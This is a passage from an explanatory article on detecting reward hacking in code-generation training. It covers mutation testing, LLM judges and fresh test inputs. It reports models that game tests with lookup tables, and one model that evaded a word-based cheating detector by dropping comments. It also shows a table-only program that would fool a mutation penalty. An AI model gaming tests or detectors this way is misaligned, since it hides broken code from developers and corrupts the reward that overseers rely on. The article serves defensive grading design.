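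Both trials had much more reliable detectors than a surviving mutant. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating required editing one of the files, so comparing the files before and after would expose every case. A rule that flags B would be much noisier. Penalizing cheating also doesn't make the remaining programs correct. With strong penalties in the *HACKTRACE* trial, 27–32% of attempts passed honestly, but only 16–17% passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests.

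### What a penalty might teach a model

Neither trial penalized surviving mutants, so the effects of such a penalty on a model's habits can only be inferred. The mildest effect would be that the model stops writing caches and fast paths. Its programs would stay correct but could become slower, and a reward based only on correctness wouldn't reflect the slowdown.

The model might also stop writing fallbacks. That does no harm in the table of month lengths, but in a web server, code that handles a missing setting or a lost connection may be essential even though no test reaches it. Rewarding a model for removing such code would make the software more fragile.

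A worse outcome is that the model keeps the table and deletes the general branch:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return TABLE[n]
```

This program passes all six tests, and changing any answer in the table makes one of them fail, so its mutation score for such edits is perfect. It also has no guard to switch off. A penalty for unconstrained branches would therefore rank this program above A, even though it crashes on every number outside the table and A gets most of them right.

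The model could also learn to write programs like C, whose loop runs in every test, and so escape the narrower rule.

Jiang and colleagues saw a model adapt like this to a weak detector. They based the penalty on a simple classifier that looked at the words and symbols in the code. By step 240, it gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5, largely because the model had stopped writing comments in them. Cheating was back up to 46% of passing attempts in training. The detector that read the model's internal activity still flagged 96% of the shortcuts; it wasn't part of that reward.

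### Asking a judge or a person

A judge can tell from reading the code, without new tests, that B's cache is a harmless shortcut and that A's table hides a broken loop. Mutation testing leaves the judge less to read, because the judge sees only flagged candidates and knows which branch to examine.

But judges vary in quality. Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to decide whether programs were cheating and compared its labels with human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.81. In *HACKTRACE*, most labels came from GPT-5.4, and the labels matched a human reviewer's on 97% of 305 attempts, for a kappa of 0.94. The reviewer had help from a language model, so the two sets of labels weren't fully independent.

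People are too slow to check every flagged candidate during training. Schuler and Zeller needed an average of 15 minutes to classify a mutant, and at that rate 100 candidates would take 25 hours.

Asking the judge for an input is safer than asking it for a verdict. A judge that suspects A's loop can suggest trying 9, and the grader can compare A's answer with the reference solution's. If the judge is wrong about the code, the grader has wasted one test run but hasn't lowered a correct program's grade. This also makes it harder for a model to earn reward by persuading the judge with comments. The method doesn't help if the judge misses the problem and suggests nothing.

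### Inputs generated after submission

A table can't contain answers to inputs created after the model wrote it. Testing on fresh inputs therefore works against A, C and the bare lookup table, and the grader doesn't need to decide which code is the general branch.

*Multi-step SWE* uses this approach in tasks where agents upgrade software from one version of a standard to the next. The official test suites for these standards are public, and an agent could store the expected outputs, so the benchmark also grades solutions on altered versions of the tests. For software that runs Ethereum transactions, for example, it changes the account balances and the transactions' computation limits, which changes the correct outputs.

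The benchmark's speed tests also needed a fix. While attacking its own grading code, the team wrote a cache that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs. This made one encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Generating new inputs at the start of grading didn't prevent this, because the timing code reused them on every call. The grader now changes the inputs for each timed call.

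Fresh inputs don't help much if one fixed answer is usually right. In the benchmark's web-layout task, most elements have the display value `block`, so a program that always printed `block` would get most of those values right. The grader therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. *Multi-step SWE* doesn't report how many wrong submissions its fresh inputs caught, and it acknowledges that some of its graders may still reject correct behavior.

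For a short function, surviving mutants can guide the choice of inputs. Of the 94 numbers from 1 to 100 outside A's table, A reports 28 as prime, where it disagrees with a mutant that always returns `False`, and 66 as composite, where it disagrees with one that always returns `True`. All six of A's mistakes are among the 28. Ten random numbers from each group would miss all six mistakes about 5% of the time, compared with 23% for 20 random numbers from all 94.

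The main difficulty is producing valid inputs with trustworthy answers. This is easy when the input is a whole number and the reference solution is a function, but much harder for a change to a web framework, where one input may be a small website. Random inputs also add luck to the reward, so all attempts at the same problem should be tested on the same inputs.

### Choosing a response

The table below is an inference from these examples and studies, and no published trial has tested it. It assumes that the grader has a reference solution and has already removed known equivalent mutants. The second column counts only wrong answers, not time-outs, and excludes failures on true base cases, such as 1 in the primality task.

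| Mutants of the general branch | Tests with the guard off | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All killed | No wrong answers | B, once the tests include 5 | Keep the grade |
| Some survive | No wrong answers | B with the original six tests | Keep the grade for now, add tests for the survivors and regrade every attempt |
| All survive | No wrong answers | A's table with B's loop | Keep the grade for now, and add tests with inputs that get past the guard |
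| Some or all survive | Wrong answers | A and C | Hold the reward, run fresh inputs, and give 0 if any answer is wrong |
| All killed | Wrong answers | The function that counts 7s correctly only below 100 | Same as for A and C |
| No general branch, or no valid input reaches it | Not informative | The bare lookup table and the table of month lengths | Ask a judge or a person which inputs the task allows, then test those outside the table |

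Under these rules, a candidate loses its reward only if it gives a wrong answer to a valid input, not just because a mutant survived. Some wrong programs will keep their reward because the fresh inputs miss their mistakes, but the model has no reason to delete a correct cache or fallback.

Without a reference solution, a grader often can't tell whether A's answers to fresh inputs are right. It could then leave the suspicious attempt out of the training update, so the model gets neither a reward nor a penalty for it. Jiang and colleagues cite similar work by Parekh (2026), which uses a detector's predictions to filter how flagged attempts contribute to training. Leaving out a correct program wastes an attempt, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid writing such programs.
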